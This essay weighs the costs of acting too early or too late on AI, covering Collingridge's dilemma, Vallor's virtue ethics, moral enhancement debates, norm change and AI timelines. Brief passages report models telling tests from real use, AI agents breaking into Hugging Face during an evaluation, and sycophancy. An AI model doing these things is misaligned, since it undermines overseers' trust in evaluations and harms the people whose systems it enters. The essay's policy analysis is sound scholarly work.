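# Acting too late or too early on AI: the cost of an unprepared society and the cost of premature regulation

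## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread faster than policymaking has adapted to it, but people who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Some argue that society will not develop the character and institutions it needs for powerful AI before that AI arrives, so every year of delay in reform does harm. Others argue that lawmakers who regulate a technology they do not yet understand will write mistakes into law that will be hard to remove. Both arguments are about the harm from acting at the wrong time, so in principle one can compare them.

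In December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. "Powerful AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts across most intellectual work and can act on its own. Today's systems meet that description in some fields but not in others.

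An unprepared society is one that has powerful AI before it has the virtues, norms and institutions to use it well. (The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the traits of character in question technomoral virtues.)

### Reform and regulation

Ethical reform means deliberate change in the character, norms, professional practice and institutions that govern how people build and use AI, whether or not the law requires it. Regulation means binding rules on AI that a public authority can enforce. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

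AI companies provide an example of reform without law. In 2025 twelve of them published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most such efforts remain voluntary. They also find little evidence so far on how well companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run, so it is still uncertain how this reform of professional practice affects conduct.

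Environmental impact assessment shows the reverse, that a law can pass without bringing reform. Many countries require developers to study a project's likely harms before building it, in the hope that the study will shape the decision. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, these formal assessments have rarely achieved that aim, and some have degraded into largely procedural requirements, which a developer can meet without changing the project.

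Civil aviation has both. Authorities certify aircraft and license pilots, and the industry has habits that inspectors could not enforce on every flight: crews train for failures, operators track minor faults meticulously, and airlines learn from one another's incidents. Fatal accidents have declined for decades. The use of general-purpose chatbots for health questions has neither. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. It warns that such use can cause harm that is hard to detect where nobody monitors it systematically and no regulatory framework covers it.

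A practice can also move from one category to another. A few jurisdictions, for example, have begun to turn parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal requirements. The distinction between reform and regulation matters because a person can consistently want reform now and regulation later. Evidence that society is unprepared is a reason for reform, but it doesn't by itself show that the reform must come through a statute. Even if early statutes go wrong, that is no reason for engineers, doctors or schools to put off changing their own practice.

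### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but by then firms have invested, users have adjusted their lives to it, and groups with an interest in the technology will resist any change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that at that stage "control has become costly and slow".

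Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* uses the car as an example. In 1906, before cars were in wide use, a Royal Commission studied the risks they might bring to Britain's roads and thought the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to reduce them face economic and political hurdles. Regulators now have the knowledge the commissioners lacked, but much less power to shape the car.

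Collingridge called a technology at this late stage "entrenched". Economists use a related term, lock-in, for a state in which a choice has become very costly or impossible to reverse. Lock-in is a matter of degree, and Collingridge measured it by the control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. As Genus and Stirling recount, Collingridge found this cost to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure. Competition makes entrenchment worse because rival firms or states concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking at alternatives. AI fits much of this description, since its developers compete hard and have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

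Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that early choices about a technology can become locked in as norms, market positions or regulation. Both sides of the dispute therefore worry about lock-in, one about technology and the other about rules.

How strong is the dilemma? Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, recast it as a formal argument, which makes it easier to test:

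1. Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what changes to make, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and time-consuming.
2. If it is at the early stage, control is not possible.
3. If it is at the late stage, control is not feasible.
4. Therefore control is either not possible or not feasible.

The argument is valid, but the premises are too strong. The first assumes that if a technology is new then its risks must be unknown, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* contains a good reply to this. A new factory process may be novel in every respect and still emit familiar pollutants, whose movement through air and water chemists already understand. Most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over about forty years were of this sort. The third premise fails too, at least as a general truth. Governments let millions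 of dirty cars onto the road and only then began to clean them up, which was slow and contentious but did happen. (Catching up late works only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible, as the article concedes.)

So the dilemma is a tension that varies from case to case. The same article lists three kinds of risk that societies have found hard to manage: those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people and political systems respond to the technology, and those that arise from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, is close to a textbook case of the third kind and arguably fits the other two as well. Past success with known pollutants is therefore weak evidence that regulators can safely catch up with AI later.

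### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

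Evidence is delayed partly for scientific reasons. The tests that developers run before releasing a model do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Evidence is also delayed because developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and the safety problems that came up during development. Settling the science would not remove this second obstacle, and neither would time alone, so a government that waits without also demanding disclosure may learn little.

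The 2026 evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in why acting early is a problem. For Collingridge, there is not yet any good ground for control at the early stage. In the 2026 version, early action can itself do harm, because a bad measure may stay in place.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the same term with a different emphasis, warning that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late for the decisions that evidence was meant to inform. UN News (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait", arguing that governments and people will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules. This is Collingridge's problem of power, and the argument may well be right. But his advice follows from the dilemma only if waiting does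 more harm than a badly made rule would. Neither scientific body asserts this; both present evidence and leave policy recommendations to others.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can act early or wait, and the risk can turn out to be serious or slight. This gives four outcomes, two of which are errors.

| | The risk proves serious | The risk proves slight |
|---|---|---|
| **Act early** | Protections are in place when the danger comes, provided that they fit it | Error: society pays for protections it did not need, gives up benefits, and may find the rules hard to repeal |
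| **Wait** | Error: society meets the danger unprepared, at a time when control has become costly | Society keeps the benefits and pays for no needless rules |

The table is a simplification, and some of what it leaves out matters later. One example is the proviso in the top left cell, because acting in time is not enough if the rule addresses the wrong harm. If Parliament had responded to the 1906 commission with strict limits on dust, it would have acted early against a technology whose risks did prove serious, but it would have done nothing about the most serious of them.

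In the columns, "serious" has to mean serious if nobody acts, because successful precaution makes a risk look slight in retrospect. Nuclear power is the standard example. In the 1970s many people considered its risks catastrophic and beyond normal methods of assessment. Yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts no projected deaths from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its projected radiation deaths from Fukushima in 2011 round to zero. The article attributes this record largely to layers of redundant safety in equipment, procedures and training. At Chernobyl, where design, training and operation were all bad, roughly 35 people died soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 more will die early of cancer. Precaution also did harm, since the evacuation around Fukushima, which kept radiation exposure low, led to about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people.

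"Act early" covers both reform and regulation, and the error in the top right cell is not equally bad for the two. A hospital that trains its staff to check an AI system's advice, and then finds the system reliable, has lost some hours of training and can stop. A statute is harder to reverse because legislators usually have to pass another one to undo it.

### What makes a rule premature

It is tempting to call a rule premature whenever it turns out badly. That would make the word useless to anyone who has to decide in advance. Here, premature regulation means regulation adopted when waiting for more knowledge would have had a lower expected cost. The expected cost of an option is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together, and the probabilities are the ones that were reasonable at the time of the decision. (Waiting also preserves the freedom to choose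 differently later, which economists count as a benefit under the name of option value.)

By this definition, a rule that proved useless was not necessarily premature, just as a household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not made a mistake. A rule that worked was still premature if the legislature passed it on a hunch when a few months of study would have settled the question at little risk.

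"What was known at the time" should include what regulators could have found out by reasonable inquiry, which for AI includes what they could have required companies to disclose. In the 1930s, a single scientist dominated research on lead in the environment, and that scientist's findings came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was wrong. Genus and Stirling cite the case as an example of how a few experts can control a field. If regulators could be excused for anything their favoured expert had not told them, almost no decision would count as badly timed.

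The date of the decision also matters, because the evidence on AI can change within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a lasting way, though Yoshua Bengio, the chair, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July AI agents, including some from OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, could pursue that goal, and worked in surroundings that did not stop it. In September Bengio said that all three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory (Hindustan Times, *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). The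 same binding rule on autonomous agents would have been easier to call premature in February than in September. But the new evidence came from an actual break-in, so waiting for it meant that some harm happened first.

The idea of premature regulation does not apply to a rule, even a mistaken one, if no future finding would change the case for it. Chesterman notes that governments regulate to correct market failures, but also to defend rights or to settle who must answer for a decision. Chesterman's example is a ban on letting AI systems decide to kill in armed conflict. The ban rests on the belief that a human being must take responsibility for that choice, so the case for it would remain even if machines were shown to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

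### Why the two costs are hard to compare

The harms of an unprepared society and of premature regulation are hard to compare, mainly because they affect different people at different times and are not equally certain.

This is usually thought to favour delay. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. A company that must postpone a product knows what it will lose that quarter and can hire people to argue its case, but future victims of fabricated sexual images do not yet know that they have a stake. Benefits and harms are also divided unevenly between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers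 and China has 15%, while most countries lack the expertise even to assess the most capable models. Much of the world would therefore bear risks from systems that it cannot build or inspect.

The usual account, however, leaves out the benefits that a bad rule prevents. Compliance costs are visible and fall on firms, but these lost benefits are as diffuse as any harm from AI. They can also be large, as in electricity generation. The UCLA Law Review article cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. If excessive caution about nuclear reactors ever kept a coal plant running, it contributed to some of those deaths, but no one could say which. Similarly, if a rule kept an AI system out of the clinic, no one could identify the patients whose cancer the system would have caught earlier.

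The estimates are also not equally reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, is now solid, but that evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. An accountant can estimate a year's compliance costs with reasonable confidence, but no one can do the same for the harm from a society losing control over its AI systems, and estimates of benefits that never arrived are not much better. If decision-makers count only what they can measure well, they will give too much weight to compliance costs and too little to loss of control and missed benefits, which are both larger.

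## The argument that the needed virtues will not develop in time

One case for early action rests on character. Its proponents hold that people need certain traits and habits to live well with powerful AI, that most people and institutions lack them, and that too little time remains to acquire them at the usual pace. Few proponents set out the whole argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Using powerful AI well requires traits of character and collective habits that are not now widespread.
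2. Such traits and habits form slowly.
3. Powerful AI will arrive before they have formed.
4. If it does, the resulting harm will be grave and hard to undo.
5. Starting reform earlier would reduce that harm.

Therefore, delay in ethical reform is costly.

The first three premises amount to a prediction that society will be unprepared, and the fourth concerns how much that would matter. The fifth, that acting now would make a real difference, is easy to overlook, but someone who rejected it could accept the other four and still see no reason to hurry. It doesn't require reform to be complete when powerful AI arrives, because half-formed habits may still prevent some harm. Even if all five premises are true, it doesn't follow that the harm from delay exceeds every other harm.

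### Vallor on an unpredictable future

Shannon Vallor has given the fullest defence of the first two premises. In the introduction to *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she starts from a condition she calls "acute technosocial opacity". Technologies and the social practices around them now change so quickly that people cannot picture the life they are making choices for. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha had much less of this problem, because they could assume that their pupils' children would face roughly the same moral situations as their pupils. Moral advice depends on this kind of assumption, since people rarely act on an ideal until they can imagine living by it.

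Vallor thinks this condition defeats the two main modern theories of ethics. Immanuel Kant's theory tells people to ask whether they could will that everyone in relevantly similar circumstances act on the same principle. That works tolerably well for lying, but it is harder to apply to a world in which devices record everything people do. To decide whether to will such a world, people would have to know who will control the recordings, who may see them and how they will be used, and nobody knows that yet. The same problem arises for a world in which everyone lives alongside social robots.

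Utilitarians tell people to choose the action expected to bring the most happiness to everyone affected, which requires at least rough probabilities for the outcomes. Vallor argues that new technologies have too many possible effects, and interact with one another too much, for anyone to estimate these probabilities. She adds that John Stuart Mill, a founder of the theory, admitted how heavily utilitarians rely on centuries of experience of what makes people happy. That experience comes from a human environment that is now changing, so it is unclear how much of it still applies.

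An obvious reply is that if the future is too opaque for rules and forecasts, it should also be too opaque for anyone to know which character traits will be useful in it. Vallor concedes that no ethical theory can remove this opacity, but she compares the virtues to a blind man's cane, which helps him move through surroundings he cannot see. The idea is that honesty or humility will help in nearly any future, while a detailed rule helps only in the future its author had in mind.

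That seems right about detailed rules but less convincing about general ones, since "do not deceive people" is likely to stay useful for about as long as the virtue of honesty. Her doubts about probability are also a problem for the argument from delay. If nobody can put even rough odds on the outcomes, nobody can calculate the expected harm from waiting, and the claim that delay is harmful has to rest on weaker grounds.

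### Twelve virtues, and three of them at work

*Technology and the Virtues* lists twelve technomoral virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom, which unifies the others. Vallor bases the list on a comparison of Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and presents it as provisional. She describes the virtues as new alignments of moral capacities that people already have, though the conduct they call for is new.

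Vallor defines honesty as an exemplary respect for truth, together with the practical skill to express that respect appropriately in technological settings. The skill is the harder part. Suppose a manager has a chatbot write her staff's yearly appraisals. Every sentence may be true, and she may read each one before she signs, but an employee praised for his patience with new colleagues will assume that somebody noticed it, when nobody did. A rule against lying would not prevent this. Requiring people to disclose every use of AI would, but so many documents would carry a notice that readers would stop looking at them. An honest manager has to work out what her reader will assume, and then either write that part herself or say that a chatbot wrote it. Vallor admits that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like.

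Humility includes recognising the limits of what people know about their technology. It matters a great deal in those who release AI systems, because tests before release are so unreliable. When an agent passes every test, a developer who lacks humility can take this as proof that the agent is safe. A humble developer concludes only that the tests found nothing wrong, and so releases the agent to a few users first, watches what it does and keeps the means to withdraw it. A regulator would struggle to tell the two developers apart on the day of release, because both have the same test results to show.

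Vallor defines care as a skilful and emotionally responsive disposition to meet other people's needs in person. A reviewer for the magazine *Comment* picks out an example from her second book on the subject, *The AI Mirror* (2024), of an AI system that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors. The system quickly searches a long list of volunteers, which people do badly, and leaves the conversation to a human being. A chatbot that took the calls itself would cost less and be available at any hour, but the volunteers would lose the practice that makes them good at counselling. But some callers may find no volunteer free. A caring person has to weigh that too, and Vallor's definition doesn't settle how much weight to give it.

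### How people acquire them

Virtue ethicists hold that nobody is born with these traits. Vallor said on a Carnegie Council podcast that people become virtuous, if they ever do, through daily practices and habits, and that what they repeatedly do matters more than what they say they intended. A person starts by imitating someone admirable, acting well before it comes naturally. This is unpleasant at first, but with enough repetition it becomes easy and eventually enjoyable.

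Habit is the first of seven elements that Vallor finds in all three ancient traditions. The others are understanding one's relationships and roles, examining one's own conduct, deliberately directing one's own development, noticing what matters morally in a situation, judging well what to do about it, and extending moral concern to the right beings to the right degree.

A junior doctor learning when to overrule a diagnostic AI needs cases in which the system is wrong, a senior colleague who handles such cases well, and enough feedback to find out when the mistake was her own. She would have all three with an old instrument, but with a new one her senior colleague is a beginner too, and the hospital may replace the model by the time the ward has got used to it. This gives premise 2 some support that is specific to AI, because practice takes time and developers keep changing the systems that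 people are practising on.

Vallor thinks individual effort isn't enough to develop the virtues, so families, schools and communities have to cultivate them and institutions have to support them. She wrote in 2016 that societies must commit significant educational and cultural resources to this "very soon".

### What The AI Mirror adds

In her first book Vallor worried mainly that virtue would grow too slowly, but in *The AI Mirror* she argues that it could also shrink. She contends that AI systems trained on data about people reflect past human judgements as a mirror reflects a face. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, gives the examples of algorithms that assist in hiring and parole decisions. People who hand such decisions to a system lose chances to exercise judgement. "We acquire virtues by doing", Vallor writes in a passage that Comment quotes, so these people gradually lose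 the virtue too, a process she calls "moral deskilling".

The mechanism is plausible. A parole officer who only confirms a risk score stops looking for what the score leaves out, and officers who join later never learn to look. If this happens widely, premise 2 is too mild, because a society that delays reform will move further from the virtues it needs. This would also somewhat support premise 5, because keeping a practice going is usually easier than reviving it after everyone who knew it has retired.

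Vallor's view of premise 3 has held up less well. As Story explains, she denied that developers were on a direct path to artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because a mirror does not think. She wrote that the systems of the day could not "think their way out of a paper bag". Later systems have done enough in mathematics that her doubt is now little reason to expect a long wait for such AI. But moral deskilling does not require powerful AI. A mediocre scoring system can displace a parole officer's judgement as long as the parole office trusts it. Someone who rejected premise 3 could therefore still use Vallor's work to argue that delay does harm.

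Story objects that people usually get over their confusions about a new technology without a special programme of moral reform. Arthur Conan Doyle believed the photographs of the Cottingley fairies were real, but people now understand the limits of photographic evidence. This is a fair point about the eventual outcome, though it is less reassuring about how quickly people adjust, because photography was some eighty years old when Doyle was fooled. Learning what a photograph can prove is also probably easier than staying alert while using a system that is nearly always right.

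### Related arguments with different remedies

Savulescu and Persson (2012) reach a similar diagnosis by way of evolution. In *Unfit for the Future*, they argue that human moral psychology lags behind human power, though they had climate change and weapons of mass destruction in mind, not AI. For most of the last 150,000 years or so, they write, people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and used tools that affected a few acres. Evolution equipped people for that life, so they fear losses more than they value equal gains, care most about the near future and a small circle of family and friends, and feel much less responsible for harm that a large group causes together than for harm they cause alone. This last tendency applies to AI development, since thousands of engineers, investors and users contribute to a system and few of them will feel responsible for its effects.

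Savulescu and Persson do not expect democracy to make up for these biases. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which concerns voters who each decide independently between a right and a wrong option. If 10,001 such voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the same arithmetic works in reverse. If a common bias reduces each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. (Real voters influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme in both cases.)

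Savulescu and Persson think that moral teaching has had modest success since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, and that education and social reform alone are unlikely to work quickly enough. They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or devices that would strengthen people's moral motivation and be used alongside education. They admit that this research is at an early stage and may not produce results in time, or at all.

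In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom "lags dangerously behind". He wants people to manage today's risks, avert tomorrow's and become a society that no longer creates such risks. But he expects this dangerous period to last for the next few centuries, and even slow moral growth might be enough in that time. His account therefore supports the premise about grave and lasting harm much more directly than the premise that powerful AI will arrive before the needed virtues do.

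Ord also likens humanity to an adolescent and speaks of "civilizational virtues". Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether this can be more than a metaphor. He defines a civilizational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilization that produces good outcomes or is good in itself, and argues that a group can have a virtue that its members lack. For example, individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but the scientific community has routines that slowly weed the mistakes out. On most of the accounts he considers, however, a good result is not enough for a virtue, so a market that makes everyone richer does not count if nobody in it was trying to do that.

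The virtues he suggests include patience, caution and technological stewardship. One example of stewardship is how countries dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He is unsure whether humanity is coordinated enough yet to count as an agent, because no authority stands above states. He proposes gradually building better institutions and means of coordination, which people can then use to build still better ones.

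The most prominent recent version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether society's systems possess the maturity to wield the power that AI will give them. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it might also take considerably longer. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon be very capable, but little if any in their believing that society is too immature for it.

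Amodei says that the outcome will depend on "our character", but most of his remedies are policies, such as export controls on chips, better data on lost jobs and progressive taxation. He considers voluntary action by companies an easy choice but is more careful about regulation, because rules can backfire. In January he recommended limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports more. He also puts hope in researchers who shape the character of AI models, which is different from improving the character of the people who use them.

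| | Premises best supported | Main danger in view | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor | 1, 2 and 5 | New technologies in the hands of people without the virtues to use them | Moral education and practice, with technology designed to help |
| Savulescu and Persson | 1, 2 and 4 | Climate change and weapons of mass destruction | Research into moral bioenhancement, alongside education |
| Ord | 1 and 4 | The permanent loss of humanity's future | Managing risks now and becoming a safer society |
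| Sandberg | 1 | Catastrophes that a poorly coordinated world cannot prevent | Better institutions and coordination |
| Amodei | 3 and 4 | Powerful AI within a few years | Voluntary action, limited rules, work on the character of AI models |

None of these writers defends all five premises equally well, so the whole argument has to be assembled from several of them, and their accounts don't fit together perfectly. When Savulescu and Persson call moral change slow, they mean dispositions that have hardly altered since the Stone Age, whereas Vallor means habits, which a person can acquire in years. Starting ordinary reform five years earlier could matter a good deal if the obstacle is habits, but it will achieve little if the obstacle is these older dispositions, in which case premise 5 depends on a treatment that nobody has yet developed. Vallor's more modest version of premise 2 therefore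 supports the case for urgency better.

### Is character stable enough to reform?

Some philosophers, among them Gilbert Harman and John Doris, doubt that most people have the stable traits that virtue ethicists talk about. Their view, called situationism, is that behaviour depends heavily on small features of the situation. Situationists often cite a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk, and placed a man slumped in a doorway on their route. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

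Forty students is a small sample. Virtue ethicists can also reply that they never claimed virtue was common, and a finding that it is rare fits premise 1 quite well. The experiment counts more strongly against premise 5, or at least against one way of acting on it. If being in a hurry affected the students more than a parable they were about to discuss, a course in AI ethics will probably do little for engineers who are racing a rival company to release a model. Reformers would do better to give engineers more time and a protected right to object. These changes in professional practice still count as ethical reform, but they change the engineers' situation first and their character only later.

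### Could good institutions do the work instead?

Kant thought that even a nation of intelligent devils could organise a state, because good laws would set their selfish aims against one another. Perhaps AI requires sound institutions rather than better people. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, a critique of Savulescu and Persson, noting that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and ended because institutions enabled people to collaborate against it, without any prior improvement in human nature. The reader also suspected that more moral sensitivity might even deepen some disputes. India tends to treat climate change as a matter of colonial justice, while the United States tends to treat it as a pollution problem, and greater moral earnestness on both sides would not bring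 them together.

This objection defeats any version of premise 1 that requires nearly everyone to become virtuous. But the premise also covers collective habits, which institutions depend on. Environmental impact assessment, for example, is a sound procedure that decayed into paperwork in some places when the people running it no longer cared about its purpose. Sandberg compares an institution's rules to a skeleton that needs people to move it.

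A narrower claim survives, which is that society needs working institutions and enough people of good character in the positions where rules don't settle what to do. For AI, those positions include the teams that decide on releases, the officials who inspect them and the professionals who act on AI advice. These groups have thousands or perhaps millions of members, whom employers and professional bodies already select and train. They could change faster than a whole population, which makes premise 2 less gloomy and premise 5 more credible.

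### Is moral psychology as fixed as it looks?

Allen Buchanan praised Savulescu and Persson's book but later rejected its picture of human nature. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution left people with a flexible moral psychology. People grow suspicious of outsiders when they face disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, but they can extend their concern much further when life is secure. The abolition of slavery, the spread of human rights and the rise of concern for animals all happened without any change in human biology. On this view, moral progress mostly needs the right social conditions, and bioenhancement is of minor importance at best.

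The historical examples are strong evidence that human morality is not stuck in the Stone Age, but weaker evidence that it can change in a few years, since each of those movements took generations. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the theory is right that insecurity makes people less generous to outsiders, society may find cooperation hardest during the transition that requires it. Buchanan and Powell's view would then support early reforms that reduce insecurity, such as help for people who lose their jobs.

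### Who reforms the reformers?

Andersson argues that if people are as morally deficient as Savulescu and Persson say, the people who design and supervise moral enhancement will be deficient too, and will build their own faults into it. But if some people are good enough to run the programme safely, humanity's need for it is less clear. In the discussion under the article, Andersson accepts that the same reasoning applies to ordinary moral education, though he considers education less risky. Vallor recognises the difficulty in her own proposal and calls it a "bootstrapping problem", because the vices that make reform necessary also prevent people from seeing how urgent it is.

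One commenter replied to Andersson that fallible people need not be bad people. They may judge well most of the time but occasionally fail, with catastrophic results. If so, they can use their good judgement to guard against their lapses, as someone might hand over their car keys before a party. Vallor answers that reform can proceed in small steps. Traditional moral education makes people want better technology, better technology improves their habits, and people with better habits then design still better technology.

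Both replies show that reform can begin, but neither shows that it will be quick. Vallor's steps help only if people complete several of them before the technology changes. The first step is also uncertain. The Comment reviewer complains that Vallor repeatedly calls for wise use of AI in *The AI Mirror* but gives little guidance on what that would involve. This weakens premise 5, because starting early helps people much less if they do not know what to start on. They could still begin in places such as hospitals, where the needed habits are fairly clear.

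### Could AI teach the virtues?

The last objection is to the assumption that moral growth will stay slow while the technology speeds up. AI might speed up moral growth too. A chatbot can present the opposing case to a user who has heard only one side, or show a committee that it has overlooked some people's interests. Physics World's *Lost in the mirror* quotes Vallor herself as saying that AI could "strengthen our humane virtues". Sandberg goes further and suggests that humanity might need AI as part of its collective reflection to govern itself as a single agent.

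If this is right, delay does less harm, because people who began later with a better tutor might catch up with those who began early. But the result would depend on how the tutor works. Users get practice from a system that asks questions and leaves the decision to them, but not from one that delivers a verdict, and moral deskilling begins with that loss of practice. Users may also prefer a tutor that flatters them, and Amodei lists sycophancy among the faults that researchers have already observed in AI systems. People would already need some honesty and self-control to choose the more demanding tutor.

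## How fast norms change, and what AI and law do to them

The argument from character depends on the claim that people acquire new habits and standards more slowly than developers build powerful AI. Nobody has measured how long a population takes to become humbler or more honest, but pollsters have tracked other changes in what people consider acceptable, some for more than sixty years. Their figures give a rough idea of how fast norms change.

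### Smoking and same-sex marriage

Americans came to believe fairly quickly that cigarettes caused cancer, but they gave up smoking much more slowly. In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and in 1964 the Surgeon General, who speaks for the US government on public health, concluded that smoking caused the disease in men. In 1958, Gallup found that 44% of Americans thought smoking caused cancer, and by 1968, 78% did. In the National Health Interview Survey, a large federal survey, 42% of adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1990. The share took some forty years to halve and was under 12% in 2022.

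Researchers usually give several reasons for the delay. Nicotine is addictive, and tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt about the evidence. Legislators also moved in steps, banning broadcast advertising in 1971, raising taxes, and restricting smoking on planes and in offices well before bars. From the 1980s, evidence that smoke harmed bystanders led people to see smoking as a harm to colleagues, not just a private risk. Even so, Gallup did not find majority support for a smoking ban in all public places until 2011, when 59% supported one, up from 39% ten years earlier.

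Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster. Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages in 1996, 53% in 2011 and 70% in 2021. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the General Social Survey for 1988 to 2010 and found that most of the change came from people revising their views rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. Personal contact seems to have been one cause. When the Pew Research Center asked people who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds, in a 2013 survey, about a third said they knew someone who was gay.

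A rise from 27% to a majority in fifteen years is about as fast as large moral changes go in the polling record, and even that understates the time it took, because campaigners had been working for decades before 1996. Most people also had to do little except approve of something that others would do. Smokers had to change a daily habit while an industry kept selling them cigarettes. The habits that AI calls for look more like giving up smoking. A manager who intends to write her own appraisals has to give up the convenience of using AI each time, and companies profit if she uses it.

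Both cases are also successes, which makes them an optimistic sample, and both kinds of progress can be reversed. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2025. People can change their behavior very quickly when they can see a danger. Most Americans started wearing face masks within weeks in the spring of 2020, though most of them later stopped. So premise 2 seems right for lasting change without an emergency, and a reasonable range for such change is fifteen to forty years.

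### Forecasts of powerful AI

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the group's forecasts forward sharply. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would certainly count as powerful AI, will arrive before 2028.

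Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They extrapolated from the new estimate in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

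Most of these methods start from METR's estimate or from figures about Anthropic's own work, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Data from other companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the 2025 scenario had projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released it in the same detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

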